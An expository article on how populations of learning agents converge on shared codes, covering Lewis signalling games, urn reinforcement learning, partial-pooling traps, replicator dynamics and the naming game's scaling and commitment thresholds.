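# How populations of learning agents converge on a shared code, and what prevents it

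## What does it mean for a population to share a code?

People who speak the same language agree on what thousands of words mean, though they never explicitly negotiated most of those meanings. Philosophers, physicists, linguists and computer scientists study how such agreement arises by having simple agents repeatedly play a game that rewards them for communicating successfully with initially meaningless symbols. After enough rounds, the symbols usually acquire meaning for the players, but not always the same meaning for every player. Some populations settle on one set of signals that any member can read. Others keep several sets, so a signal that works in one part of the population fails in another.

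In this literature, an agent is anything that takes turns in such a game and adjusts its behaviour based on what happened in earlier turns. Its code is the mapping between meanings and symbols that it uses to speak and to interpret. A convention is one of several equally good options that people or agents keep to because others do. Driving on the right is a common example, since driving on the left would work as well if everyone did it.

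### Two states, two signals

The smallest game in which a code can arise is a signalling game that goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, describes its usual modern form. A sender learns which of two equally likely states holds, say whether a lamp is red or green. The sender then passes one of two signals, such as the nonsense syllables ka and mo, to a receiver who cannot see the lamp. The receiver presses a red button or a green one. Both players gain 1 if the button matches the lamp and 0 if it does not, so neither can gain by misleading the other.

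Two codes solve it. In one, ka means red and mo means green, and in the other the meanings are swapped. The sender has four fixed ways to play (either code, always ka, or always mo) and the receiver has four fixed ways to respond, which makes sixteen combinations. The two in which sender and receiver follow the same code earn the reward in every round, and the two in which they follow opposite codes never earn it. The other twelve earn it half the time, which is no better than the receiver could do by ignoring the signal.

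Nothing in the task favours either code. Swapping the two syllables turns the first code into the second without changing the states, buttons or rewards, so any reason for choosing one is an equally good reason for choosing the other. The codes also carry the same amount of information. Before any learning, a signal leaves red and green equally likely. Under either code, it raises the probability of the correct colour from 1/2 to 1, which is one bit by Freeborn's measure (the base-2 logarithm of the new probability over the old).

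More reasoning does not help the players choose between equally good codes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes the same problem with two friends who want to meet for dinner at one of two restaurants and have no preference between them. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to select solutions to such games by reason alone, but under their theory, each friend should choose at random. If the two players in the lamp game each picked a code by coin toss, they would match half the time and get an average reward of 0.5, the same as they could get without any signals.

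So something outside the logic of the game must determine which code a population adopts. Lewis proposed salience, the way one option stands out. The idea came from Thomas Schelling, who asked people where and when they would meet a friend in New York with no chance to confer, and found that most chose noon at Grand Central Station. The philosopher Brian Skyrms replied that salience is unnecessary. In models where successful strategies spread, certain signalling games almost always end in a working code, and which one depends on chance differences in the starting point. Robert Sugden, an economist, objects that learners converge only if they already extrapolate from past patterns in the same way, so something very like salience is still needed. Neither ka nor mo stands out much, though salience may matter more for agents that start with a vocabulary learned from people.

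Lewis defines a convention as a regularity that everyone conforms to and expects everyone else to conform to. People's preferences must roughly coincide, and if all but one conform, each must prefer that the last person does too. There must also be an incompatible regularity that would have worked as well if people had adopted it instead. Finally, all this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A pair of learning programs can meet the conditions on behaviour but can hardly meet the one on knowledge. Philosophers have also attacked the common-knowledge condition for reasons unrelated to machines. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated people whose religion teaches that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their words are still conventional, because whether a language is arbitrary depends on the situation and not on what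 anyone believes about it. If Burge is right, agents that store only a tally of past rewards can have conventions too.

### Who plays, and with whom

Two kinds of agent recur in current work. A neural agent is a neural network that starts with random parameters and changes them in response to rewards. Its first messages are therefore noise, as Galke and Raviv (2024) stress in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*. A language-model agent is a large language model, already trained on human text, that reads the rules and the results of earlier rounds and replies with its choice. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) studies groups of these agents. Agents in older simulations are much simpler, and some consist only of a list of words and a rule for adding and deleting them. Some agents only speak or only listen, while a bidirectional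 agent does both.

A population is the set of participating agents. If any agent can meet any other, the population is well-mixed. Otherwise, an interaction graph represents each agent as a point and joins two agents with a line if they can meet. *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (Baronchelli, 2017) compares agreement on several such graphs, and *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (Graesser, Cho and Kiela, 2019) gives each line a weight that sets how often the pair plays. A population has reached consensus when all its agents use the same convention, and it is fragmented when several conventions persist in different parts of it.

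### Picking an object, agreeing on a name

Many experiments with neural agents use a variant of the lamp game called the referential game. The sender sees an object, often a photograph, and sends a message. The receiver gets the message and has to pick out the sender's object from a handful of candidates, the rest of which are distractors. Mortensen (2024), in *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication*, counts this among the simplest and most common set-ups in the field. With ten candidates, a random guess is right 10% of the time, so a 50% success rate is well above chance, though it would be no better than guessing in the lamp game. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, use a version in which both agents see the whole scene and a single symbol has to single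 out one object in it, so the best symbol for a face depends on the faces beside it.

In the naming game, a population only has to agree on a name for one thing. In the minimal version that Baronchelli describes, every agent starts with an empty list of words, and a speaker and a hearer are picked at random each round. The speaker says a random word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer already has the word, the round is a success and both agents delete every other word they hold. If not, the hearer adds it. For example, if a speaker with ka and zu says zu to a hearer with mo and zu, both keep only zu. If the speaker had said ka instead, the hearer would have ended up with three words. The population reaches consensus when every agent has the same single word on its list.

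The games also differ in what a player finds out after a failure. In the naming game the speaker can point, so the hearer always learns what the word was for. Toquebiau and colleagues reveal the right object to a listener that guessed wrong. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025), the sender and receiver are in separate environments, the sender never sees which action the receiver took, and the only things both observe are the signal and the reward. The less the players observe in common, the weaker the evidence from repeated success that they interpret the signals alike.

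### From Lewis to neural networks

The idea that language rests on convention is old, and so is the difficulty with it. As Bertrand Russell remarked in 1921, elders who could not yet speak could hardly have met and agreed to call a cow a cow. David Hume had already argued in the eighteenth century that a convention needs no promise, only each person's sense that going along benefits them if the others do too. Lewis developed that idea with game theory in *Convention* (1969), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the topic as dormant between Hume and Lewis.

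Steels (1995), in *A Self-Organizing Spatial Vocabulary*, placed five simulated agents on a grid and had them refer to one another by name or by position, in exchanges that Steels called language games, after Wittgenstein. After 200 conversations, the agents' vocabularies hardly overlapped, and three of the five agents used the most widespread name. After about 1,000, most of the vocabulary was in place and conversations succeeded at least 80% of the time. Steels plotted the share of agents using the same word for a meaning separately from the share of successful conversations. Later work has not always kept these two measures separate.

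In *Emergent language*, Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2025) describe early simulations as hand-crafted and date the surge in work on neural agents to 2016–2018, when researchers turned to agents that learn by trial and reward. As early as 1991, Gregory Werner and Michael Dyer had simulated animals, each run by an artificial neural network, whose females guided males towards them with discrete signals. The newer agents could handle photographs, but Toquebiau and colleagues list many studies that used only two agents, or agents that could speak but never listen.

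### Five measurements

Researchers may claim that a group of agents learned to communicate because the agents succeed at a task, use the same symbols, understand one another, can interpret their own signals, or can be understood by strangers. Kondylidis and colleagues criticize researchers for routinely inferring shared interpretation from task success alone.

Task success is the share of rounds that agents win with their assigned partners. It depends on how often they would win by guessing, and it doesn't show how they win.

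Whether agents use the same symbols has to be measured separately. Toquebiau and colleagues measure it with conventionality, the probability that two randomly chosen agents utter the same symbol for the same thing in the same scene.

conventionality = Σ u(u − 1) / (N(N − 1))

N is the number of agents, and u is the number that use a given word. If two different agents are drawn at random, the first uses that word with probability u/N. Of the remaining N − 1 agents, u − 1 also use it, so the second matches the first with probability (u − 1)/(N − 1). Multiplying these probabilities and summing over all the words in use gives the probability that the two agents use the same word.

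If eight of ten agents say ka for a red lamp and two say zu, the formula gives (8 × 7 + 2 × 1)/(10 × 9) = 58/90, or 0.64. If they split five and five, it gives (20 + 20)/90, or 0.44. If one agent uses a different word from the other nine, the value is 0.8, and if all ten use different words, it is 0. After 1,000 conversations, Steels's five agents all used the same name for one member of the group, a conventionality of 1. For another member, three used one name and two used another, a conventionality of 0.4.

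A value near 0.5 on this measure can come from two groups, each always using its own word, or from agents that all switch between the same two words. A population that says "ka" whatever colour the lamp is scores a perfect 1 but communicates nothing about the colour.

A low value doesn't imply failure either. Suppose five of the ten agents say ka for red and mo for green, while the other five say zu for red and pi for green. Every agent has learned to understand all four syllables, so they can still communicate.

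| Lamp | Speaker | Syllable | Every listener presses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | one of the first five | ka | red | success |
| red | one of the other five | zu | red | success |
| green | one of the first five | mo | green | success |
| green | one of the other five | pi | green | success |

Success is 100% and conventionality is 0.44. If each agent knew only its own two syllables and guessed at the rest, conventionality would still be 0.44, but success would drop to 72%, because agents would speak the same way but understand less. Perfect success without a single convention also depends on spare symbols. With only ka and mo, the second camp could differ from the first only by reversing the code, and a listener would have to know who was speaking to interpret a syllable. Toquebiau and colleagues found that populations of neural agents with fixed roles drift towards the arrangement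 in the table.

Mutual intelligibility is the success rate when one agent or group interprets the signals of another. A may interpret B's signals better than B interprets A's. Researchers can test mutual intelligibility on pairs that the interaction graph kept apart during training. In the table, it is perfect between the two camps, although they produce different signals. Graesser and colleagues use the term differently, to mean an agent's ability to play the game against itself.

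An agent's ability to understand its own signals is worth measuring separately, though the measure makes sense only for bidirectional agents, which both send and receive. For example, one agent might say ka for red and mo for green, but interpret ka as green and mo as red. A second agent does the reverse. The two understand each other without error, but either one fails every time when paired with a copy of itself. *Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks* (2022) calls such signalling hybrid, since the agent sends with one code and receives with another. Kondylidis and colleagues call these exchanges successful misunderstandings and detect them by checking whether the sender, given its own signal, would have acted as the receiver did. The hybrid agent lacks something close to what *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes, an arbitrary regularity by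 which an individual coordinates with its own past and future selves.

Intelligibility to strangers is the hardest to achieve. The usual test is cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs (Graesser and colleagues use the term for ordinary play between partners that trained together). Suppose two populations each reach perfect consensus in the lamp game without meeting. Half the time they will have settled on the same code, and members of one will understand members of the other perfectly. Otherwise they will misread every message. Average accuracy between the populations is therefore 50%, no better than guessing, even though agents within each population understand each other perfectly.

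Some experiments instead test how readily a newcomer learns the code. Steels added a sixth agent to five that already shared a vocabulary. Within 300 conversations it had learned most of the common words, though it still used a private name for one of the other agents. Toquebiau and colleagues trained a newcomer as a listener and counted the interactions it needed to reach 95% success.

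## How do two learners settle on a code, and when do they get stuck?

If the players of the lamp game could talk beforehand, they would pick one of the two codes. In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009) suggest that, without talking, the sender might choose a code at random and stick to it, so that the receiver eventually conforms. This works only if the players' roles differ from the start. But players can also settle on a code without knowing that the other exists, as long as each does more often whatever has worked before.

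### Balls in urns

Suppose the sender has two urns, one for each colour of the lamp, and each starts with one ball marked ka and one marked mo. The receiver also has two urns, one for each syllable, and each starts with one ball marked red and one marked green. When the lamp shows red, the sender draws a ball at random from the red-lamp urn and says the syllable on it. If the syllable is ka, the receiver draws a ball at random from the ka urn and presses the button named on it. Both players put their balls back. If the button matches the lamp, each player also adds another ball of the same kind to the urn they drew from. Otherwise, the urns stay the same.

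A choice's weight is the number of its balls in the urn, and the chance of making that choice is its weight divided by the total weight. Economists call this rule Roth–Erev learning, and psychologists call it Richard Herrnstein's matching law.

The table shows one possible run. Whenever the sender adds a ka ball to the red-lamp urn, the receiver adds a red ball to the ka urn, so one set of four counts describes both players' urns.

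| Round | Lamp | Syllable | Button | red–ka | red–mo | green–ka | green–mo | Chance of success next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 1 | red | ka | red | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.514 |
| 2 | green | ka | red | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.514 |
| 3 | green | mo | green | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.556 |
| 4 | red | ka | red | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.587 |

The success in round 1 raises the weight of ka in the red-lamp urn from 1 to 2, so the sender's chance of saying ka for red rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The receiver's chance of pressing red on hearing ka rises by the same amount. With a red lamp, the players succeed with probability 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 11/18. With a green lamp they do worse than before, at 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/12, because the sender still says ka half the time and the receiver now tends to take it for red. The average is 37/72, barely better than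 guessing. The success in round 3 helps more because it links mo to green, which fits what the players learned in round 1.

Call the four counts a, b, c and d, in the order of the table. A formula in Argiento and colleagues' proof then gives the chance of success as

1/2 + (ad − bc)² / (2(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

The product ad grows as the players move towards the code in which ka means red, and bc grows as they move towards the opposite code. When the two products are equal, the syllables carry no information. Because the formula squares the difference between the products, an equal lead for either code raises the chance of success by the same amount, and that chance never falls below one half.

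Argiento and colleagues proved that these learners end up with a perfect code when there are two states, two signals and two acts, an independent fair coin chooses the state in each round, and every urn starts with one ball of each kind. With probability 1, the share of successful rounds tends to 1 as the game continues, and each of the two codes emerges with probability 1/2. If the urns start with other positive amounts, the players still reach a perfect code, but one code may be more likely than the other. The theorem does not establish how many rounds this takes.

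The proof depends on the difference ad − bc. Learning can settle only at a perfect code or where this difference is zero. But each round, on average, moves the difference further from zero, and the random draws move it off zero to begin with. So the players cannot settle on useless signals. The hardest step was ruling out a drift towards extremes where the share of successes involving one colour or one syllable shrinks to zero.

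### A third colour

The guarantee fails once the lamp can show a third colour. Let it show red, green or blue with equal probability, and let the players have three syllables, ka, mo and zu. Suppose the sender says ka for both red and green, and sometimes mo and sometimes zu for blue. The receiver sometimes presses red and sometimes green on hearing ka, and always presses blue on hearing mo or zu. The players are always right about blue and, on average, right half the time about red and green, so they succeed in 2/3 of rounds. Game theorists call this partial pooling, because the sender pools some states under one signal.

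Three syllables are enough for a perfect code, but the players are wasting one, and neither can do better by changing alone. Suppose the sender divides blue equally between mo and zu, and the receiver divides ka equally between red and green. They would have a perfect code if the sender began to keep zu for green and mo for blue and, at the same time, the receiver began to press red on ka and green on zu.

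| | Receiver carries on as before | Receiver changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sender carries on as before | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Sender changes | 1/2 | 1 |

If only the sender changes and uses zu for green, the receiver still presses blue. If only the receiver changes, half the blue rounds fail. Partial pooling is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing alone. A perfect code is a strict equilibrium, meaning that either player does worse by changing alone. Under partial pooling, the sender can divide blue between mo and zu in any proportion, and the receiver can divide ka between red and green in any proportion, without affecting the success rate.

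Argiento and colleagues had seen simulated urn learners end up in partial pooling, but they doubted the evidence. Such learners change so slowly that a pair that seemed stuck might still have been on its way to a perfect code. They left open whether learners can get stuck when there are three states, and Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) showed in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* that they can.

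Their model is the same urn scheme with any number of equally likely states, as many acts as states, and any number of signals. They proved that the chance of success never falls on average from one round to the next, and that with probability 1 it converges to some value. They also proved that the proportions of balls approach the set of points where the average change is zero, and that every pattern that meets a simple condition has a positive probability of being the final outcome.

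If we draw a line between each colour and each syllable that continues to succeed for it, the lines divide the colours and syllables into clusters. The condition is that every colour and syllable has a line, and every cluster contains only one colour or only one syllable. Each cluster adds one colour's share to the success rate, so the long-run rate is the number of clusters divided by the number of colours. Hu and colleagues give an example that reaches 80% of the best possible rate, as four clusters would with five colours and five syllables.

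This condition also explains why two colours are a special case. If red and green shared ka, mo would have no colour left to stand for, so the only permitted patterns are the two perfect codes. Three colours and three syllables allow six perfect codes, but also nine patterns in which two colours share one syllable and the third colour has the other two. Hu and colleagues remark that most common languages have flaws of this sort. They prove that each pattern has some chance of emerging, but their theorem doesn't give the size of that chance.

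Urn learners can stay in such a pattern forever because their memory never fades. Suppose that in the partial-pooling case the green-lamp urn holds one zu ball among 100, and the zu urn holds one green ball among 100. The lamp shows green a third of the time, so the two rare draws happen together in about one round in 30,000. Every other combination involving these two balls fails and adds no balls. By the time each urn holds 1,000 balls, the chance is one in 3 million. Because the chance falls with the square of the number of balls, the expected number of these successes over infinitely many rounds is finite, and it's possible that none ever comes. In the patterns that Hu and colleagues describe, links outside the clusters succeed only finitely often.

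### Evolving populations

The same trap awaits populations in which strategies spread by reproduction or imitation. The standard model is the replicator equation. Let x be the share of a large population that uses some strategy, W its average payoff, and V the average payoff of the whole population. Then

dx/dt = x(W − V).

Strategies that do better than average become more common, and the rest become less common. According to Hu and colleagues, the average behaviour of urn learners follows an equation of the same form, with links between colours and syllables in place of strategies. The payoff of a link is its share of all the balls, divided by the share it would have if colours and syllables were unrelated. After round 4 in the first table, red–ka has 3 of the 7 balls. The red-lamp urn holds 4/7 of all the balls, and ka balls also make up 4/7, so the payoff of red–ka is (3/7)/(4/7 × 4/7),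 or 1.31. Green–mo has a payoff of 1.56, and the two links of the opposite code have 0.58 each. The average, weighted by balls, is 1.17, so the links of the first code are growing at the expense of the others.

Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, analyzed the replicator equation for a population whose members each send half the time and receive half the time. Each strategy combines a sending part and a receiving part, so there are 16 possible strategies for two states and 729 for three. With two equally likely states, a starting mixture of strategies picked at random evolves to a perfect code with probability one. With three or more states, whatever their probabilities, a positive proportion of starting mixtures never reach a perfect code. In a later paper, Huttegger found that these results basically carry over to some general classes of evolutionary dynamics.

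That proportion may be small. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games*, simulated separate populations of senders and receivers with three equally likely states. About 4.7% of random starting points led to partial pooling. To check that these populations were stuck and not just slow, they calculated how small departures from partial pooling change over time. Departures that bring in other strategies die out as long as some senders use mo for blue while others use zu, and some receivers take ka for red while others take it for green.

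The looseness protects the imperfect code. Suppose it disappears, so that all senders use mo for blue and all receivers take ka for red. Then nobody says zu and nobody presses green. A few newcomers who use and understand zu as green lose nothing when they play with the others, and they succeed every time with one another, so their numbers grow. But if some senders already use zu for blue, a newcomer who hears it will press the wrong button. And if some receivers sometimes press green on ka, a newcomer who says zu for green loses those successes.

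*Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal proto-language* (Pawlowitsch, 2006) reached the general rule from a different puzzle. Martin Nowak and David Krakauer had simulated a population whose members came to share a code that left some signals unused while some events had to share a signal. They conjectured that such a code could be evolutionarily stable, meaning that natural selection would drive out any small group of rivals. Earlier work by Karl Wärneryd implied that it could not, because only perfect codes are evolutionarily stable. Pawlowitsch resolved the conflict with a weaker condition, neutral stability. Rivals to a neutrally stable code may survive alongside it, but they can't do better against one another than the code's users do against them.

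In such a code, one signal can stand for several events, and several signals can stand for one event. But two signals can't both stand for the same two events, and the code can't have both an unused signal and an event that nobody ever infers. The partial-pooling code meets these conditions. The receiver can do no better than guess the likeliest colour for each syllable. If the sender says mo for blue with probability x and zu otherwise, the best guesses score 1 for ka, x for mo and 1 − x for zu, a total of 2 out of 3 however the sender divides blue. A similar limit applies to senders facing the receiver's side of the code, so rivals that do as well with the code's users as those users do with each other can't score above 2/3 among themselves either. Pawlowitsch (2008) concludes in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal signaling system* that the replicator dynamics need not lead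 to a perfect code.

### When one colour is more common

Even with two colours, the players can get stuck if the lamp favours one of them. If it shows red nine times in ten, a receiver who always presses red succeeds 90% of the time without listening. The receiver does better by pressing green on hearing mo only if the sender is more than nine times as likely to say mo when the lamp shows green as when it shows red. With a fair lamp, any excess is enough, so even a slight accidental pattern in the sender's behaviour can start a code.

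Huttegger proved that when two states have unequal probability, a positive proportion of starting populations end up with receivers who ignore the signals and senders who use both syllables regardless of the lamp. Simulations suggested that when one state is close to certain, nearly as many starting points lead to such failures as to perfect codes. The failures also reduce success less in these cases. If the lamp is red 99% of the time, a perfect code raises success by only one percentage point over always pressing red. Argiento and colleagues saw the same outcome in simulated urn learners but had no proof. They thought that some disturbance of the learning rule might be needed to guarantee a perfect code in these cases.

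### Getting out

Nothing favours one division of blue between mo and zu over another, so chance can alter it freely. Huttegger argued that a series of these small chance changes, known as neutral drift, could move a population from partial pooling to the vulnerable point where nobody uses zu and nobody presses green. A perfect code can take over from there, so partial pooling may not last in a population subject to this drift.

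Drift can't lead a population to a better code, though, if nobody is left to try it. Huttegger and colleagues tested this in simulations with finite populations of senders and receivers. At each step, a new member replaced a randomly chosen one in each population. The odds that the new member adopted a given strategy depended on the strategy's payoff and number of users. In runs without mutation, a strategy that died out never returned. In runs with mutation, new members sometimes picked a strategy at random. The table shows how often simulations with three states ended at or near a perfect code, which in the runs with mutation meant an average success rate above 85%.

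| Senders, and as many receivers | No mutation | 1% mutation | 5% mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93% | 94% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 41% | 63% | 80% |

The smallest populations drift most and did worst, because chance eliminated good strategies along with bad ones. Mutation reintroduced lost strategies and helped at every population size. But it also kept some members experimenting even after a population had reached a near-perfect code, so these populations succeeded in about 98% of rounds with 1% mutation and only about 90% with 5%.

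Mutation also changes the outcome in infinitely large populations. With two states and 1% mutation, about 98.7% of senders and receivers end up with the winning code, and useless signalling remains unstable until the mutation rate reaches one third. With three states, the whole range of partial-pooling mixtures shrinks to a single unstable point. Departures from that point grow at a rate of only about 0.003 per unit of time, whereas without mutation, departures from the middle of the range die away at a rate of 1/6. This calculation covered only six sender strategies and six receiver strategies. For the full game, Huttegger and colleagues used simulations, which always ended near a perfect code with mutation rates of 1% and 0.1%.

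For two urn learners, forgetting could serve some of the purpose that mutation serves in a population. Suppose every weight shrinks by 1% in each round. An urn can then never hold more than about 100 balls' worth of weight, so a new success still noticeably changes the odds however long the game has lasted. But forgetting also erases choices that the players have stopped making, just as a small population loses its rare strategies. The players would therefore still need to choose at random now and then. If each did so in one draw in a hundred, a sender trying zu for green would meet a receiver trying green on zu at a low but steady rate, whereas for learners who never forget that chance falls toward zero. The random choices would again cause a few failures for as long as the game continued.

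## How does one name win across a whole population?

Each player in the lamp game has one partner, and the urn learners never forget a success. Agents in a population, however, must match partners who have learned from other agents. The minimal naming game shows that a well-mixed population can still settle on a single word, provided its agents forget quickly.

*Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, 2006) uses very simple agents. A random speaker says a random word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer has the word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the hearer adds it to its list. The agents keep no record of how often a word has worked, and they don't try to pick the best one.

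Baronchelli and colleagues assume there are so many possible words that agents never invent the same one twice. No word then stands for two objects, so each object can be treated as a separate naming game, and studying one game is enough. The assumption also rules out partial pooling, in which one syllable stands for two colours.

### Four agents, seven games

Here is one possible run with four agents, who all start with empty lists.

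| Game | Speaker → hearer | Word | Result | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Words on all lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 2 | ka (new) | failure | ka | ka | – | – | 2 |
| 2 | 3 → 4 | mo (new) | failure | ka | ka | mo | mo | 4 |
| 3 | 2 → 3 | ka | failure | ka | ka | mo, ka | mo | 5 |
| 4 | 4 → 1 | mo | failure | ka, mo | ka | mo, ka | mo | 6 |
| 5 | 3 → 1 | ka | success | ka | ka | ka | mo | 4 |
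| 6 | 1 → 4 | ka | failure | ka | ka | ka | mo, ka | 5 |
| 7 | 4 → 2 | ka | success | ka | ka | ka | ka | 4 |

After game 4 the two words are tied. In game 5, agent 3 happens to say ka, which leaves three agents with ka alone. If it had said mo, agents 1 and 3 would have kept only mo, and mo would have had the same lead. The lead doesn't guarantee a win, because agent 4 could have said mo in game 7, and agent 2 would then have added mo to its list.

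The population always reaches consensus eventually. From any position, there is some chance that one agent will speak twice in a row to each of the others, using the same word every time. In the first game, a hearer who lacks the word adds it, and the second game succeeds. After 2(N − 1) such games, all N agents have that word and no other. This sequence is very unlikely, but it has endless chances to occur if the games continue forever, and a population that has reached consensus never leaves it. The proof doesn't show how long this takes.

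### Half as many words as agents, then one

An agent invents a word only if it speaks in its first game. About half the agents listen in their first game instead, so a population of N agents invents about N/2 words, as the four agents did. Foxall (2017), in *The Naming Game on the complete graph*, proved this for large populations, and also proved that invention ends by the time agents have spoken an average of about ½ ln N times each, which is fewer than five times for 10,000 agents.

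In the next phase, the words spread. Nearly every game fails, because the hearer rarely has the speaker's word, and the lists grow longer. As they grow, successes become more common, and each success deletes more words. A rough calculation shows where growth stops. Suppose every agent knows k of the N/2 words, so that the hearer has the speaker's word with a probability of about 2k/N. A failure adds one word to the lists, and a success removes about 2k, nearly all the words that the two agents have. Gains and losses balance when

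1 − 2k/N = (2k/N) × 2k.

In a large population 2k/N is tiny, so k is about √N/2. At the peak, each of 10,000 agents therefore knows about 50 words for the same thing, and their lists hold about 500,000 entries in total. The calculation assumes all words are equally common, which they aren't, but in the 2006 simulations the total at the peak did grow as N^1.5, or √N per agent.

The time to the peak also grows as N^1.5. After invention ends, each game adds at most one word to the lists, so 10,000 agents need about 500,000 games to accumulate 500,000 entries. In one simulated run of this size, Baronchelli, Loreto and Steels found the peak after 620,000 games and consensus after 1.3 million, or 260 games per agent (*In-depth analysis of the Naming Game dynamics*, 2008).

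They argue that the time to consensus depends on how long it takes every agent to succeed at least once, since the population cannot agree before then. Around the peak, and long after it, a game succeeds with probability about 1/√N. An agent therefore plays something like √N games before its first success, so the whole population again needs about N^1.5 games, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. In a run with 100,000 agents, some had still not had a successful game shortly before consensus.

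In a well-mixed population of N agents, reaching consensus takes about N^1.5 games, so a population 100 times larger needs about 1,000 times as many games, or ten times as many per agent. Agents on a line who can talk only to their neighbours need about N³ games, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Naming Game Dynamics* (Marchetti, Heinsalu and Patriarca, 2020). N^1.5 has become a standard benchmark, and *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) applies it even to language models.

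Hardly any games succeed for most of the run, and then in a short last phase nearly all do. In simulations with N agents, this transition takes about N^1.25 games, so its share of the whole run shrinks as N^−0.25. In a population 10,000 times larger, that share is a tenth as large. By this phase almost everyone has the leading word on their list, so a game in which the speaker says it usually succeeds, and each success deletes many competing words. Baronchelli and colleagues compare this to how new words enter human languages, where a period of competition is followed by a rapid takeover.

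Foxall proved that hardly any words disappear before each agent has spoken about √N times, so consensus can't come much sooner than the simulations suggest. The proof does not cover the collapse from many words to a few, so the claim that consensus comes no later rests on simulations and on scaling arguments like the ones above.

### Why one word gets ahead

No word is better than another and no agent has special influence, so at first the words differ only in age. Older words are more likely to win. In 100,000 simulated runs with 1,000 agents, Baronchelli, Loreto and Steels found that a word's chance of winning fell by almost two thirds for every 150 games that passed before its invention. Early words have more time to spread while the agents' lists are still short. But the population still reaches consensus when no word has a head start because every agent begins with a different word on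 its list.

The mechanism is easiest to see when only the names ka and mo are left, so each agent has ka only, mo only, or both. When an agent with only ka meets one with both, the ka agent speaks half the time, and the other agent drops mo. In a quarter of these meetings the agent with both names says ka and then drops mo. In the remaining quarter it says mo, and the ka agent adds mo to its list. The number of agents with only ka therefore rises by one in three quarters of these meetings and falls by one in the other quarter, an average gain of half an agent per meeting.

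The same is true of mo, but if more agents have only ka, then more of these meetings favour ka. Other kinds of meeting don't affect the lead on average. When a ka agent meets a mo agent, whichever listens ends up with both words. Two agents that both have both words always succeed, and are equally likely to keep either word. If x is the share of agents with only ka, y the share with only mo, and z the share with both, and one unit of time is N games, the lead changes at the rate

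d(x − y)/dt = z(x − y).

A lead therefore grows in proportion to its own size. An exact tie could last in theory, with x and y at about 38% each and z at 24%, but the random choice of speakers, hearers and words soon breaks it. The deterministic dynamics then bring the whole population to one name.

Voter models, an older family of opinion models, lack this pull toward the more common word. If agents remember only the last word they heard, a meeting between a ka agent and a mo agent is equally likely to convert either one, so the lead wanders at random. Foxall notes that a population of N such agents takes time of order N to agree, with each agent speaking about once per unit of time. In the naming game, agreement from the worst starting point takes about 3.1 ln N, or 29 for 10,000 agents. The naming game is faster because agents who know both words usually settle on the one they meet more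 often.

The same equations describe what happens when two populations that have settled on different words merge. If chance plays no part, the larger population's word wins, however small its advantage in size. In simulations of finite populations, the smaller group's word sometimes won, but less often as the total population grew. In both the equations and the simulations, every agent was willing to give up its word.

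### When agents only half commit

In *Non-equilibrium phase transition in negotiation dynamics* (2007), Baronchelli, Dall'Asta and colleagues changed one rule so that after a success, the two agents delete their other words only with probability β, and otherwise keep their lists unchanged. The original game has β = 1. When β = 0, agents never delete words, so every agent ends up knowing every word. They can then all understand each other, but they have no convention about which word to say.

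There is a threshold between these extremes. It arises because, when an agent with only ka meets an agent with both words, the deletions that help ka now happen only some of the time, while the additions that harm it always happen. *Role of feedback and broadcasting in the naming game* (Baronchelli, 2010) also covers the case where only one of the two agents deletes. The table gives the average change in the number of agents with only ka.

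| Event | Chance | Both may delete | Only the hearer may delete | Only the speaker may delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ka agent says ka | 1/2 | +β | +β | 0 |
| agent with both says ka | 1/4 | +β | 0 | +β |
| agent with both says mo | 1/4 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Average change per meeting | | (3β − 1)/4 | (2β − 1)/4 | (β − 1)/4 |
| Threshold for β | | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

When both may delete, the equation for the lead becomes

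d(x − y)/dt = ((3β − 1)/2) z(x − y).

Above β = 1/3, any lead grows and the population reaches consensus. Below 1/3, any lead shrinks and the population drifts back towards a tie, so in an infinitely large population both words survive for good. In a finite population with β above zero, consensus is still possible, by the same argument as before, but it would take a long run of chance gains to overcome the drift back towards a tie.

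The equations also give the shares of each kind of agent at the tie:

x = y = (1 + 5β − √(1 + 10β + 9β²)) / 4β.

The 2007 paper prints 17 where this formula has 9. This error also explains why Baronchelli, Loreto and Steels give 18% instead of 38% for the tie at β = 1, but it doesn't affect the threshold. When two words are tied and β = 0.2, about 21% of agents have only ka, 21% have only mo, and 58% have both. A game fails when the hearer lacks the speaker's word, which at the tie happens with probability x, here 21%. So 79% of games succeed, although two agents chosen at random say the same word only half the time. Someone who measured only success could easily think this population was close to agreement.

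Simulations support the threshold. As β fell towards 1/3, the time to consensus grew without limit, though more slowly when agents could hold any number of words than when they had only two. Just below 1/3, two words survived. As β fell further, the number of surviving words rose to three and then higher, roughly exponentially. Baronchelli describes each of these steps as a sudden transition, like the one at 1/3.

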